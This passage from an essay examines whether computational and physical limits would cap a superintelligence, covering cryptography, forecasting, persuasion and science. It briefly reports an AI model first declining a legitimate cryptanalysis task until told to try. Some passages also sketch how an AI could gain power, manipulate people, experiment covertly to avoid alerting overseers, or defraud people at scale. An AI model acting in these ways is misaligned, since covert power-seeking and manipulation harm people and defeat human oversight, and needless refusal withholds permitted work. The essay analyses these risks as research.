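The US government tried something similar between 1962 and 1983. In Project Stormfury, aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to weaken them. In 1969 the winds of Hurricane Debbie fell by about 30 per cent after one such flight. Researchers later found that hurricanes often weaken and recover in much the same way on their own. They couldn't observe how Debbie would have behaved without the silver iodide, so they couldn't tell whether it had done anything. A superintelligence might have better models of hurricanes, but it would still need aircraft and measurements, and probably many attempts.

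However, an AI that starts with little power could gain more. Early farmers controlled only small plots, but the food they grew supported the people who cleared more land. An AI could similarly begin with something small that it controls well, such as a piece of software or a laboratory process, and use the proceeds to expand.

The parable of the roundworms in *Complexity no Bar to AI* ends with an example of what much greater power can do. The worms stop arguing about whether a cleverer creature could solve harder mazes and turn to worries that seem more urgent. A week later a property developer buys the farm, and builders flatten the compost heap with a steamroller, without having to solve a maze.

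### When a simplified system fails

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes a simplification that went wrong. In the late 18th century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to predict how much wood their forests would produce. The old forests were hard to measure because they mixed trees of different species and ages. So the foresters cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of one species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. The new forests were easy to count, manage and cut, and the first crop grew very well.

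Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the problems didn't appear until the second crop. The first crop had grown in rich soil left by the old forest, and the foresters had removed much of the dead wood and plant life that renewed it. Scott quotes an estimate that some stands lost 20 to 30 per cent of their production. Rows of identical trees were also more vulnerable to storms and insects. Later foresters tried to replace what was missing by putting up nesting boxes for birds and bringing in ants and spiders.

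The foresters left the connections out of their plan, but the trees still depended on the soil. They measured wood, so they corrected only the errors that showed up in that measurement. They also received the most important feedback about 80 years late, whereas a pinball player who misjudges a shot finds out within a second.

Modern farmers grow much of the world's food in fields as uniform as the forests in Scott's example, though they have to keep paying for fertiliser and pest control. The example therefore does not show that simplification usually fails. A superintelligence might well have measured the forest soil too, and noticed the decline decades earlier. But it could make the same kind of mistake with any connection it didn't know about, and a more powerful agent could change much more of the world before seeing the results.

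## Problems an agent cannot simplify

The Prussian foresters could decide which trees to plant, and a parcel company can settle for a route that is close to the shortest. Someone trying to read a coded message has less freedom to simplify the problem. A nearly correct key usually reveals nothing, and the sender chose the code because it was hard to break. Any useful limit on superintelligence may come from problems like this one, from problems that need new observations or experiments, or from goals that concern one particular thing.

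### Codes that are hard on purpose

RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1978, lets people send secret messages to someone they have never met. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product, N, and another number, e. To encrypt a number, the sender raises it to the power e, divides by N and keeps the remainder, which is the encrypted message. The receiver decrypts it with a private number, d, chosen so that e · d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

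With p = 5 and q = 11, for example, N is 55, and the receiver can use e = 3 and d = 27. To send 7, the sender calculates 7³ = 343, divides it by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The receiver raises 13 to the power 27, divides the result by 55 and gets 7 as the remainder. Anyone who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can work out d and read the message. In RSA-2048, a common version, N has 617 digits. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number of this kind, which took about 2,700 years of processor time.

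Most whole numbers are much easier to start factoring, because about 88 per cent of them have a factor below 100, which anyone can find with a calculator. This doesn't help against RSA, which uses the product of two huge primes and so leaves no small factors to find. The earlier replies about typical cases fail here for the same reason. A code is secure only if nearly all the keys people actually use are hard to break, which cryptographers call average-case hardness.

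An agent may be able to simplify the cases it faces even when the general problem is NP-hard. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a code on the NP-hard problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones put together. With the list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30 and a total of 39, the solver has to take the 30, then the 7, then the 2. In the code, the receiver disguised an easy list as a hard one. In 1982 Shamir found a fast way to recover an easy list from the disguised one. The general problem is still NP-hard, but the code used only cases made from easy lists. RSA relies on factoring, which most experts think is not NP-hard.

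*What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026) makes a similar point about undecidable problems, which can still have many easy cases. A code like RSA needs puzzles that users can quickly produce together with their answers, but that are hard for everyone else to solve. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, and even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that they do.

If problems that an agent cannot simplify exist, they let a weak party hold off a much stronger one. Chess players can set an opponent only the problems they can find, so a stronger program still wins. But an ordinary laptop can produce an RSA key in about a second, and no publicly known method could break it in a reasonable time on today's computers.

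The one-time pad is a code that is secure whether or not P equals NP. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses that key again. Every message of that length then fits the coded text equally well, so no reader without the key, however intelligent, can learn anything about the message from the coded text except its length.

### Ways round a code

The Soviet Union used one-time pads in the 1940s, but some pages had been printed twice. American codebreakers used the repeats to read at least parts of about 3,000 messages. Other attackers avoid the mathematics altogether. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has often done this, for instance by exploiting mistakes in software. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the exact difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important factors in a system's security.

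AI is already good at finding such mistakes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared software that other programs use for encryption. A superintelligence could therefore have a large advantage over human attackers even if every code were mathematically perfect. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their software, but an attacker needs only one important mistake that they missed.

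### What AI found in 2026

In July Anthropic reported that Mythos had also found weaknesses in the mathematics. One was in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that cut the expected number of steps needed to break a small version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, and longer keys would restore the lost security, but they would also remove much of HAWK's appeal.

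The other main result concerned AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data when the sender and receiver share a key. AES scrambles data in at least 10 rounds, and researchers often test weaker versions with fewer. Mythos sped up the best attack of its type on a 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. Encrypting them all would take over a million years at a billion billion messages a second.

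Claude at first declined to look for a better attack because AES was the most studied code of its kind. It reasoned like a sceptic who takes decades of human failure as a sign that nothing is left to find. The researcher told it to try anyway.

*Some notes about Anthropic's new results (2026)*, a post on a cryptography blog, describes the HAWK attack as far more important than the AES one. The HAWK attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of known tools. The post also explains why AI may do better against public-key codes such as RSA than against AES. A public-key code needs a mathematical structure that its owner can exploit, and an attacker may be able to exploit it too. AES needs no such structure, so its designers only had to scramble data in a way that is hard to undo without the key.

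In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had just formed to assess such discoveries. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported on 29 November that no public evidence confirmed a practical break. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the RSA claim a day later.

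On 30 November, Anthropic published findings on lattices, the mathematics behind several new codes that should resist quantum computers. Its new quantum algorithm would eventually beat the older attacks on some lattice problems if the codes were scaled up in a certain way. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard version. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice code. CIRG counts the failed attempts as evidence for the security of one family of these codes. These failures are also better evidence for a limit than human failures alone, because a different kind of mind has now tried to find an attack.

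The undisclosed findings are more serious. On 2 December, the NSA and two other government bodies confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The new quantum-resistant standards are not affected, and NIST (2026), the US agency that sets them, remains confident in their security.

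Neither the companies nor the government has named the weakened codes. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) replied that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same stronger alternatives, so the list doesn't settle the matter. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that a source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that one of these curves was broken. However, cryptographers may call a code broken even when an attack is still impractical.

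| Target | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, not yet in use | Small version about 67 million times cheaper to break | Published code that runs |
| AES with 7 of at least 10 rounds | Attack 200 to 800 times faster but still impractical | Published analysis, too slow to run |
| Quantum-resistant lattice standards | New attack worse than older ones at real sizes | Published mathematics |
| Some cryptography in use | Mathematical weaknesses | Official confirmation without details |
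| 256-bit elliptic curves | Perhaps much weaker than experts thought | Inference and an unnamed source |
| RSA-2048 | Perhaps broken | Rumour |

A secure code limits people and machines equally, so a superintelligence would have no advantage in reading the message directly. This makes cryptography one of the sceptic's best examples. But the 2026 findings show that experts can be wrong about which codes are secure. If engineers followed Adams's suggestion and used a hard problem to contain an AI, they would be relying on human judgement about what a more capable mind could not solve.

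### Opponents who respond

People can also resist a superintelligence without codes. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who picks at random wins as often as they lose on average, whoever the opponent is, so a superintelligence would have no advantage over a child who chose by rolling a die. But people are bad at behaving randomly without help, and random behaviour is useful in only some contests. An army can choose the times of its patrols at random, for example, but it always needs supplies.

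An opponent can also undo a simplification. An AI that steered someone through a long series of conversations would learn from each reply, but it would also give that person many chances to become suspicious, ask a friend or stop answering. Human manipulators face the same difficulty and sometimes succeed, so it wouldn't prevent a better manipulator from doing better than humans. However, people may watch an AI more closely than they watch one another, and they can switch off its computers, so this is one of the few limits that could restrict a machine more than a person.

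### Prediction without new data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an AI could not become much better at prediction just by rewriting itself. The target is Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion, in which

dI/dt = O / R

Here, I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But if O = I and R = 1 + I, intelligence never grows by more than one unit per unit of time. Benthall takes this as a reason to doubt an explosion. Steady growth can still pass any fixed level, however, so this result doesn't set a ceiling on intelligence.

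To find out how strong the resistance is, Benthall looks at prediction, which is useful for nearly every goal. The model is an agent that follows Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, or how likely the agent thought hypothesis H was before seeing the data D. P(H | D) is how likely it should think H is afterwards. The agent can improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It can follow the rule more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
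- **Speed.** It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It could start from better assumptions, but without data it has no intelligent way of choosing them.
- **Data.** It can collect more informative observations, but this means interacting with the world.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 60 per cent of the time. After 6 heads in 10 flips, the chance that it is biased is 55 per cent. However intelligent an agent is, it needs more flips to improve on that figure. After 60 heads in 100 flips the chance is 88 per cent, and after 600 in 1,000 it is nearly certain that the coin is biased.

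The coin has only two explanations, so anyone with a calculator can apply the rule perfectly. Real problems have far too many explanations to check, and no existing mind is known to come close to updating perfectly. Benthall shows that accuracy has a maximum but not that people or machines are near it, so extra intelligence could still bring them closer.

The model also leaves out mathematics. A perfect Bayesian agent gives every theorem a probability of 1 from the start, because a theorem is true whatever the data are, but real mathematicians have to work theorems out. The AI models that refuted ETH made no new observations of the world, yet afterwards they could predict what a proof checker would accept, which nobody could have done reliably before.

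The claim about priors is true by definition, since Benthall counts any improvement learned from data as a use of the data. But a real program may have a bad assumption built in, such as that every trend is a straight line. If it rewrites itself to consider curves and tests them on the data it already has, its predictions can improve without any new data.

Existing data can also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One described how fish oil affects the blood, and the other described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a small trial later supported the idea for some of them. A machine that had read every medical paper might find many such links, but doctors would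 still need trials to learn which were real.

Benthall accepts that a system could obtain faster hardware and better data, that the difficulty depends on the system's surroundings, and that his argument is not decisive. The argument is strongest against an AI that improves suddenly while cut off from the world. It is weaker against a connected AI, which could run thousands of instruments at once.

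A better mind can also choose better observations. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests. Mixing half of the samples, testing the mixture and repeating this with whichever half contains the virus takes at most 10. No mind could guarantee success with fewer than 10 yes-or-no tests, so a superintelligence would have no advantage over a laboratory that already uses this method, though it would have a great one over a laboratory that tests samples one at a time. Limits from data apply to everyone equally, but how much a superintelligence could gain depends on how wastefully people use data now, which varies from field to field.

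### When measuring is easier than calculating

For some problems, the relevant laws are known, but applying them takes too much computation. One example is finding the band gap of a material, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. In principle, it can be calculated from the Schrödinger equation. But describing 28 electrons on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, takes about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

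Physicists therefore use approximations. A simple one called LDA treats the electrons near each point as if they were part of a uniform cloud, and the work grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, traditionally takes work that grows with the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and GW takes 100 times as long, the times are roughly:

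| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, so complexity theorists would count them as fast. LDA often underestimates the band gap by half or more. In a 2006 comparison by Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev, an advanced form of GW did much better, but was still wrong by about 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. No standard method guarantees an error below 1 per cent for every material. A laboratory that has a sample of a material can often measure the gap within a day by shining light on the sample.

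Newer methods can reduce both the computing time and the error. Physicists have since developed versions of GW whose computing time grows only with the cube of the number of electrons. If such a version also took 100 minutes for 100 electrons, the 19,000 years would fall to about 190. Part of the error for diamond arose because the 2006 calculations left out the vibration of its atoms, which physicists can now include.

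Learned models have so far improved speed more than accuracy. On Matbench, a standard set of tests, the best models of the early 2020s took a fraction of a second to predict the band gap that a conventional calculation would give, with an average error of about 0.16 electronvolts. But the calculated gaps were often far too low. When models predicted measured gaps from a material's chemical formula, the average error was about 0.3 electronvolts. For comparison, an error of 1 per cent in silicon's gap of 1.1 electronvolts would be about 0.01 electronvolts.

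A learned model can also be more accurate than the usual approximations if it is trained on better examples. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained a model called Skala on very accurate calculations for small molecules. It predicted the energy needed to pull such molecules apart with an error of about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists regard as good enough to replace many experiments. The result was for small molecules, not band gaps in solids, but it shows that people had not already found the best approximation.

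An engineer rarely needs the exact gap of every material. A fast calculation can eliminate most of 10,000 candidates, a slower one can eliminate most of the rest, and a laboratory can make the last few. The simplification reply applies here too, and the method works well, but it requires the laboratory. A real piece of silicon also has its own impurities and defects, which nobody can work out without measuring them.

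The limit therefore mainly restricts what people and machines alike can do without experiments, although a superintelligence might find better approximations and waste fewer tests. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working first time. Without tests, the whole plan has a 33 per cent chance of working. With tests, the planner can repeat whichever step fails, but that takes time and may attract attention. If each experiment has a 2 per cent chance of alerting someone, 50 experiments have a 64 per cent chance of doing so. This would be a serious obstacle for an AI that had to work in secret, but not for a company doing the same research openly.

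### When only one thing will do

A protein designer can choose among an enormous number of chains and needs only one that works, but a doctor has to treat a particular patient. Replacing that patient with a healthier one would make the problem easier but would not achieve the goal. Similarly, a hospital could raise its survival rate by turning away the sickest people, but that would not help them.

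An agent with a fixed goal can still look for a simpler way to reach it. KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in 2024 with a rare genetic disease that lets toxic ammonia build up in the blood. Most of the danger came from one faulty gene in his liver, so his doctors did not need to calculate everything that happens in his body, which they could not have done. Within about six months, they and their colleagues designed a treatment to correct his mutation, and in 2025 he became the first person to receive a gene-editing therapy made for a single patient. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine, though his doctors did not call it a complete cure.

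Many patients have no single fault that doctors can correct. An advanced cancer may contain billions of cells with different mutations, and a treatment that kills most of them can leave the resistant ones to grow back. The doctor may also have only one chance, because a dying patient can't wait for repeated experiments. A superintelligence would have to treat the same disease in the same amount of time. It might still do much better than human doctors, because nobody knows how many of the patients who die now have diseases that could be cured with treatments people haven't found yet.

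Sometimes the information needed to reach the goal no longer exists. Aristotle is thought to have written a book on comedy, and if every copy and detailed description has perished, no intelligence can recover the text. But people can easily misjudge which information is lost. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal, leaving many of them too fragile to unroll. In 2023 three students used X-ray scans and machine learning to read more than 2,000 characters inside one of them.

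The more freedom an agent has to choose its target, the less these limits matter. An agent that wants money can pick the easiest of thousands of markets. If it wants to control a particular country, it has to deal with that country's government, army and people as they are, although it may still have many ways to gain control.

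## How much ability above the human level is worth

Suppose the best possible agent could do only slightly better than people on hard problems. The argument for a limit still has to assume that doing slightly better earns only a slightly larger reward, and that this small gain makes little difference in the long run. Chess is a useful first example because its rating system measures what an advantage is worth.

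### A small edge over many games

The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. A player rated A can expect an average score per game against a player rated B of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

*Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak Elo rating of 2882 with Komodo, probably the strongest chess program of 2016, at 3358. The gap is 476 points, so Komodo's expected score against Carlsen is about 0.94 per game.

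The expected score counts a draw as half a win, but Branwen treats it as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game. An average of 0.94 could come from 94 wins and 6 losses in 100 games, or from 88 wins and 12 draws. If no games are drawn, Komodo wins 99.8 per cent of five-game matches, as Branwen calculates, and Carlsen wins about one in 500. If Carlsen instead draws 12 per cent of games and never wins one, the best he can do is tie a match by drawing all five games, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

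Much smaller advantages also become more decisive in longer matches. A gap of 35 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.55. If there are no draws, that player wins 59 per cent of five-game matches, 84 per cent of 101-game matches and 99.9 per cent of 1,001-game matches.

The same thing happens within a game. A player with a 2 per cent chance of a serious mistake on each of 40 moves gets through 45 per cent of games without one. If the chance per move falls to 0.1 per cent, the figure rises to 96 per cent. So step 4 of the argument fails for contests with many decisions, at least when one side's mistakes don't cancel the other's.

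Ability above the human level is worth little in games with a low ceiling, such as noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence would have an expected score of 0.5 against a careful ten-year-old. Chess becomes more like this at the highest levels of play. The best programs draw so often against each other that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions. Komodo's lead over Carlsen therefore shows that there was a lot of room to improve on the best human, but not how much room there is to improve on the best programs.

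A head start can also make up for less skill. In January 2016 the chess engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him an advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo drew three and won one, a score of 0.625 per game. Four games are too few for a precise measurement, but the result suggests that an AI with fewer resources than its opponents might need a large advantage in ability to match them.

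### When small gains build up

Branwen objects to step 5 because small advantages can compound. An investor who earns 7 per cent a year turns $1 million into $29 million in 50 years, while one who earns 6 per cent ends up with $18 million. The extra percentage point is worth $11 million, but it takes 50 years to produce that gain.

A larger edge can compound much faster, but the winnings are soon limited by how much other bettors can lose. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) repeats a startup founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. That is nearly 16 doublings. Another seven months at that rate would produce $114 billion, far more than the other bettors could lose. The story is also second-hand, and founders whose programs lost money have less reason to share their results.

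Step 6 is the claim that if each AI has only a small effect, all of them together do too. This is the weakest of the last three steps, because software is easy to copy. Branwen points out that producing a human Go champion takes more than 15 years of training and a pool of millions of children to choose from, while anyone with the hardware can copy a champion program. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work is falling at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

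### Are the best people already near the limit?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few important tasks resemble chess. They think machines far outplay people at chess because people are slow, and that speed doesn't matter much in most other areas. Many other tasks, in their view, have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance and that no amount of ability can remove. They believe people are already close to that limit in some of them.

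"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are testable, and they are a stronger form of the limit argument than the one from complexity theory because they specify the tasks and the level of the ceiling.

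Irreducible error has a simple mathematical form. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The average score is then

2p(1 − p) + 2(p − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. If the true probability is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says 60 per cent scores 0.44 on average, and one who knows the true probability scores 0.42. If most political events are like this, a perfect forecaster would score only slightly better than a good one.

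But the "true" probability depends on what the forecaster can find out. A coin toss is 50–50 for someone who bets in advance, but not for someone who films the coin in the air with a high-speed camera. A superintelligence that found relevant facts others had missed could reduce both parts of the score.

Sotala uses the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, to argue that there is room for improvement. Its best participants, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the questions, such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a certain date. At the end of the first year they had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants and 0.5 for guessing. By the end of the second year their score was 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

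The scores for the two years are hard to compare because the questions differed and the superforecasters worked in teams in the second year. The 300-day result is more informative. If errors in political forecasts grew as they do in pinball, forecasting three times as far ahead would require enormously better information, but the superforecasters mostly read the same news as everyone else. Better reasoning seems to have let them forecast a good deal further ahead, at least over those months.

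However, this shows only that ordinary forecasters were well below the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about the best people, and Sotala's evidence includes no forecasters better than them. Sotala also notes that accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away. That could be the limit for any mind, or only for people.

### AI against the best forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between its professional forecasters and AI programs (bots). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

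| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*AI Forecasting in 2026* reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of −28.6 to −11.4 for the gap between the bot and professional teams in spring 2025, so the professionals were clearly better then. In summer 2026 the gap was far too small to show which team was better. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but bots took four of the top ten, up from one the season before.

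The prediction about forecasting has held so far, since the bots have caught up with people but have not overtaken them. But we would see a tie both if people were at the limit and if the bots were on their way past them. More seasons of ties would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, while a large lead for the bots would refute it.

One result of the contest suggests that the limit is further away. If both teams had known the best possible forecasts, they would have given the same probabilities and tied on every question. But they tied only on average, with large differences on individual questions, so at least one team must often have been some way from the best forecast.

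A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten. Many of the 274 were weak, but the result shows that adding more AI systems does not necessarily add ability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar tie from July 2026, when several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ForecastBench test. One of them, made by the startup Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute warns that it last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to estimate how those forecasters would do now.

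Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. It also points out that an older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so newer systems may be copying the market too. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its complaints about the test are reasonable.

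*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with those market prices. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. About 26 would pass a 5 per cent test by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests, and after that correction no forecaster did reliably better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest.

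The best evidence in forecasting for a limit near the human level is that two very different kinds of forecaster ended up close to each other and to the market price. But both could see the price, and anyone who starts from it and adjusts cautiously will end up nearby.

Market prices are not a firm limit on forecasting accuracy either. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket. The company did its own scoring, and the races were not 16 independent tests, because the superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democratic candidates in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats did very well everywhere.

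De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks the bots generally have worse judgement than people but caught up because they need less of it. In half an hour, a language model can do research that would take a human forecaster a week. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, so this is not a neutral account. But if it is right, speed matters in forecasting after all, because people often rely on judgement only when they have no time for the research.

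Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, the kind planners most need to answer. One example is how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

People and machines can also make the same mistake. Alexander notes that top human and machine forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, before the end of the year. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A single surprise like this proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction are not due to chance, and a better forecaster could correct them.

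### Persuading people

The evidence on persuasion is thinner, partly because the important experiments would be unethical. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a Google DeepMind study in which models tried to change people's beliefs or get them to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Participants lose nothing by changing a belief during an experiment, and people often give to charity anyway, so neither result shows that a machine could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

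An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues in 2025 came closer. People took a quiz and earned more money for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. The persuader was either a person, who was paid extra for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude succeeded more often, by about 8 percentage points. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers earned less.

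They did act against their own interests, but only because they had been misled about the facts, and they lost very little money. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained negotiators or fraudsters. The experiment therefore shows that a 2024 model could beat average people at persuasion, but it does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about trained people.

Two studies by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues give better evidence on whether persuasion has a ceiling. In the first, people read a single political message written by one of 24 language models. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank sharply, and the best models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. We would expect this pattern if persuasiveness had a limit near the human level.

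In the second study, almost 77,000 people in Britain had conversations with models. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, although the more persuasive versions also got more of their facts wrong. The ceiling in the first study apparently applies to what one short message can do, much as the shortest route limits what a parcel company can gain from route planning alone.

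Both studies measured small changes of opinion, so neither can show whether a much more capable system could persuade a guard to open a door. But a machine may not need to be more persuasive than a person if it can approach many more people. If a fraudster succeeds with one target in 1,000, equally persuasive software that contacted a million people would defraud 1,000 of them.

### Science and mathematics

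Narayanan and Kapoor also maintain that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that this is true only because of how they define the comparison, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person who uses it. In chess, people who worked with a program could once beat the program alone, but by about 2013 the people no longer added anything.

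The same reply offers two cases, protein structure prediction and mathematical proof, in which something other than speed held people back and they were not near an irreducible limit. The accuracy of structure prediction rose from about 40 to about 90 per cent with AlphaFold. These are strong examples against the idea that chess is a rare exception, but neither involves much chance, so they don't address the argument about elections.

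Test scores are a poor guide to how far such gains could go. Suppose a model got 98 out of 100 physics calculations right, each of which would take an expert a day. That would show it could do the expert's calculations, but a system a thousand times as capable could score at most two points higher. The test could also include only problems that someone had already solved. These are usually well defined, so the test wouldn't measure the ability to choose a good problem, which is a large part of a physicist's work.

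Open problems don't have this defect, because nobody knows their answers in advance. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, written in the proof language Lean.

A machine found this theorem after people had looked for it without success, and the theorem is itself a limit on what machines can do. It concerns how many times a computer must read its input to answer a yes-or-no question. On most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

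Proofs like this one, or the refutation of ETH, show that the best human mathematicians had not reached the limits of their field, but not how far the machines exceed human ability. Nobody publishes a full list of the problems the machines failed to solve, and people can sometimes get the same results without them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that on the day the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, someone also announced an AI-free proof of a more general version.

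### From code to finished products

A sceptic can accept that machines do some tasks far better than people and still expect this to have little effect, because people have to use the ability and each task is only one part of a longer process. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. The blogger oliviahelens quotes this passage and replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. The figures do mostly measure how seldom people used the AI systems of 2024, so they show little about what a far more capable system could do.

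Even constant use of an AI may raise output by less than the AI's speed suggests. Suppose writing code is 40 per cent of the work behind a new program, and the rest is deciding what to build, checking the code and testing it with users. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and changes nothing else, a program that took 100 hours takes 70, and developers can finish 43 per cent more programs in the same time. If the coding took no time, they could finish only 67 per cent more.

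So extraordinary ability at one task can be worth little when the other tasks stay as slow as before. This is a good argument against expecting too much from a superhuman programmer, but a much weaker one against expecting a lot from a superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including design and testing. If it did 95 per cent of the work a hundred times as fast, output would rise about 17-fold. Most of the time would then go to the remaining 5 per cent, which might be things like waiting for customers to try the product.

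Some large projects already come closer to this. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The goal was unusually clear because the new version had to do what the old one did, and nobody had to decide what to build or persuade anyone to want it.

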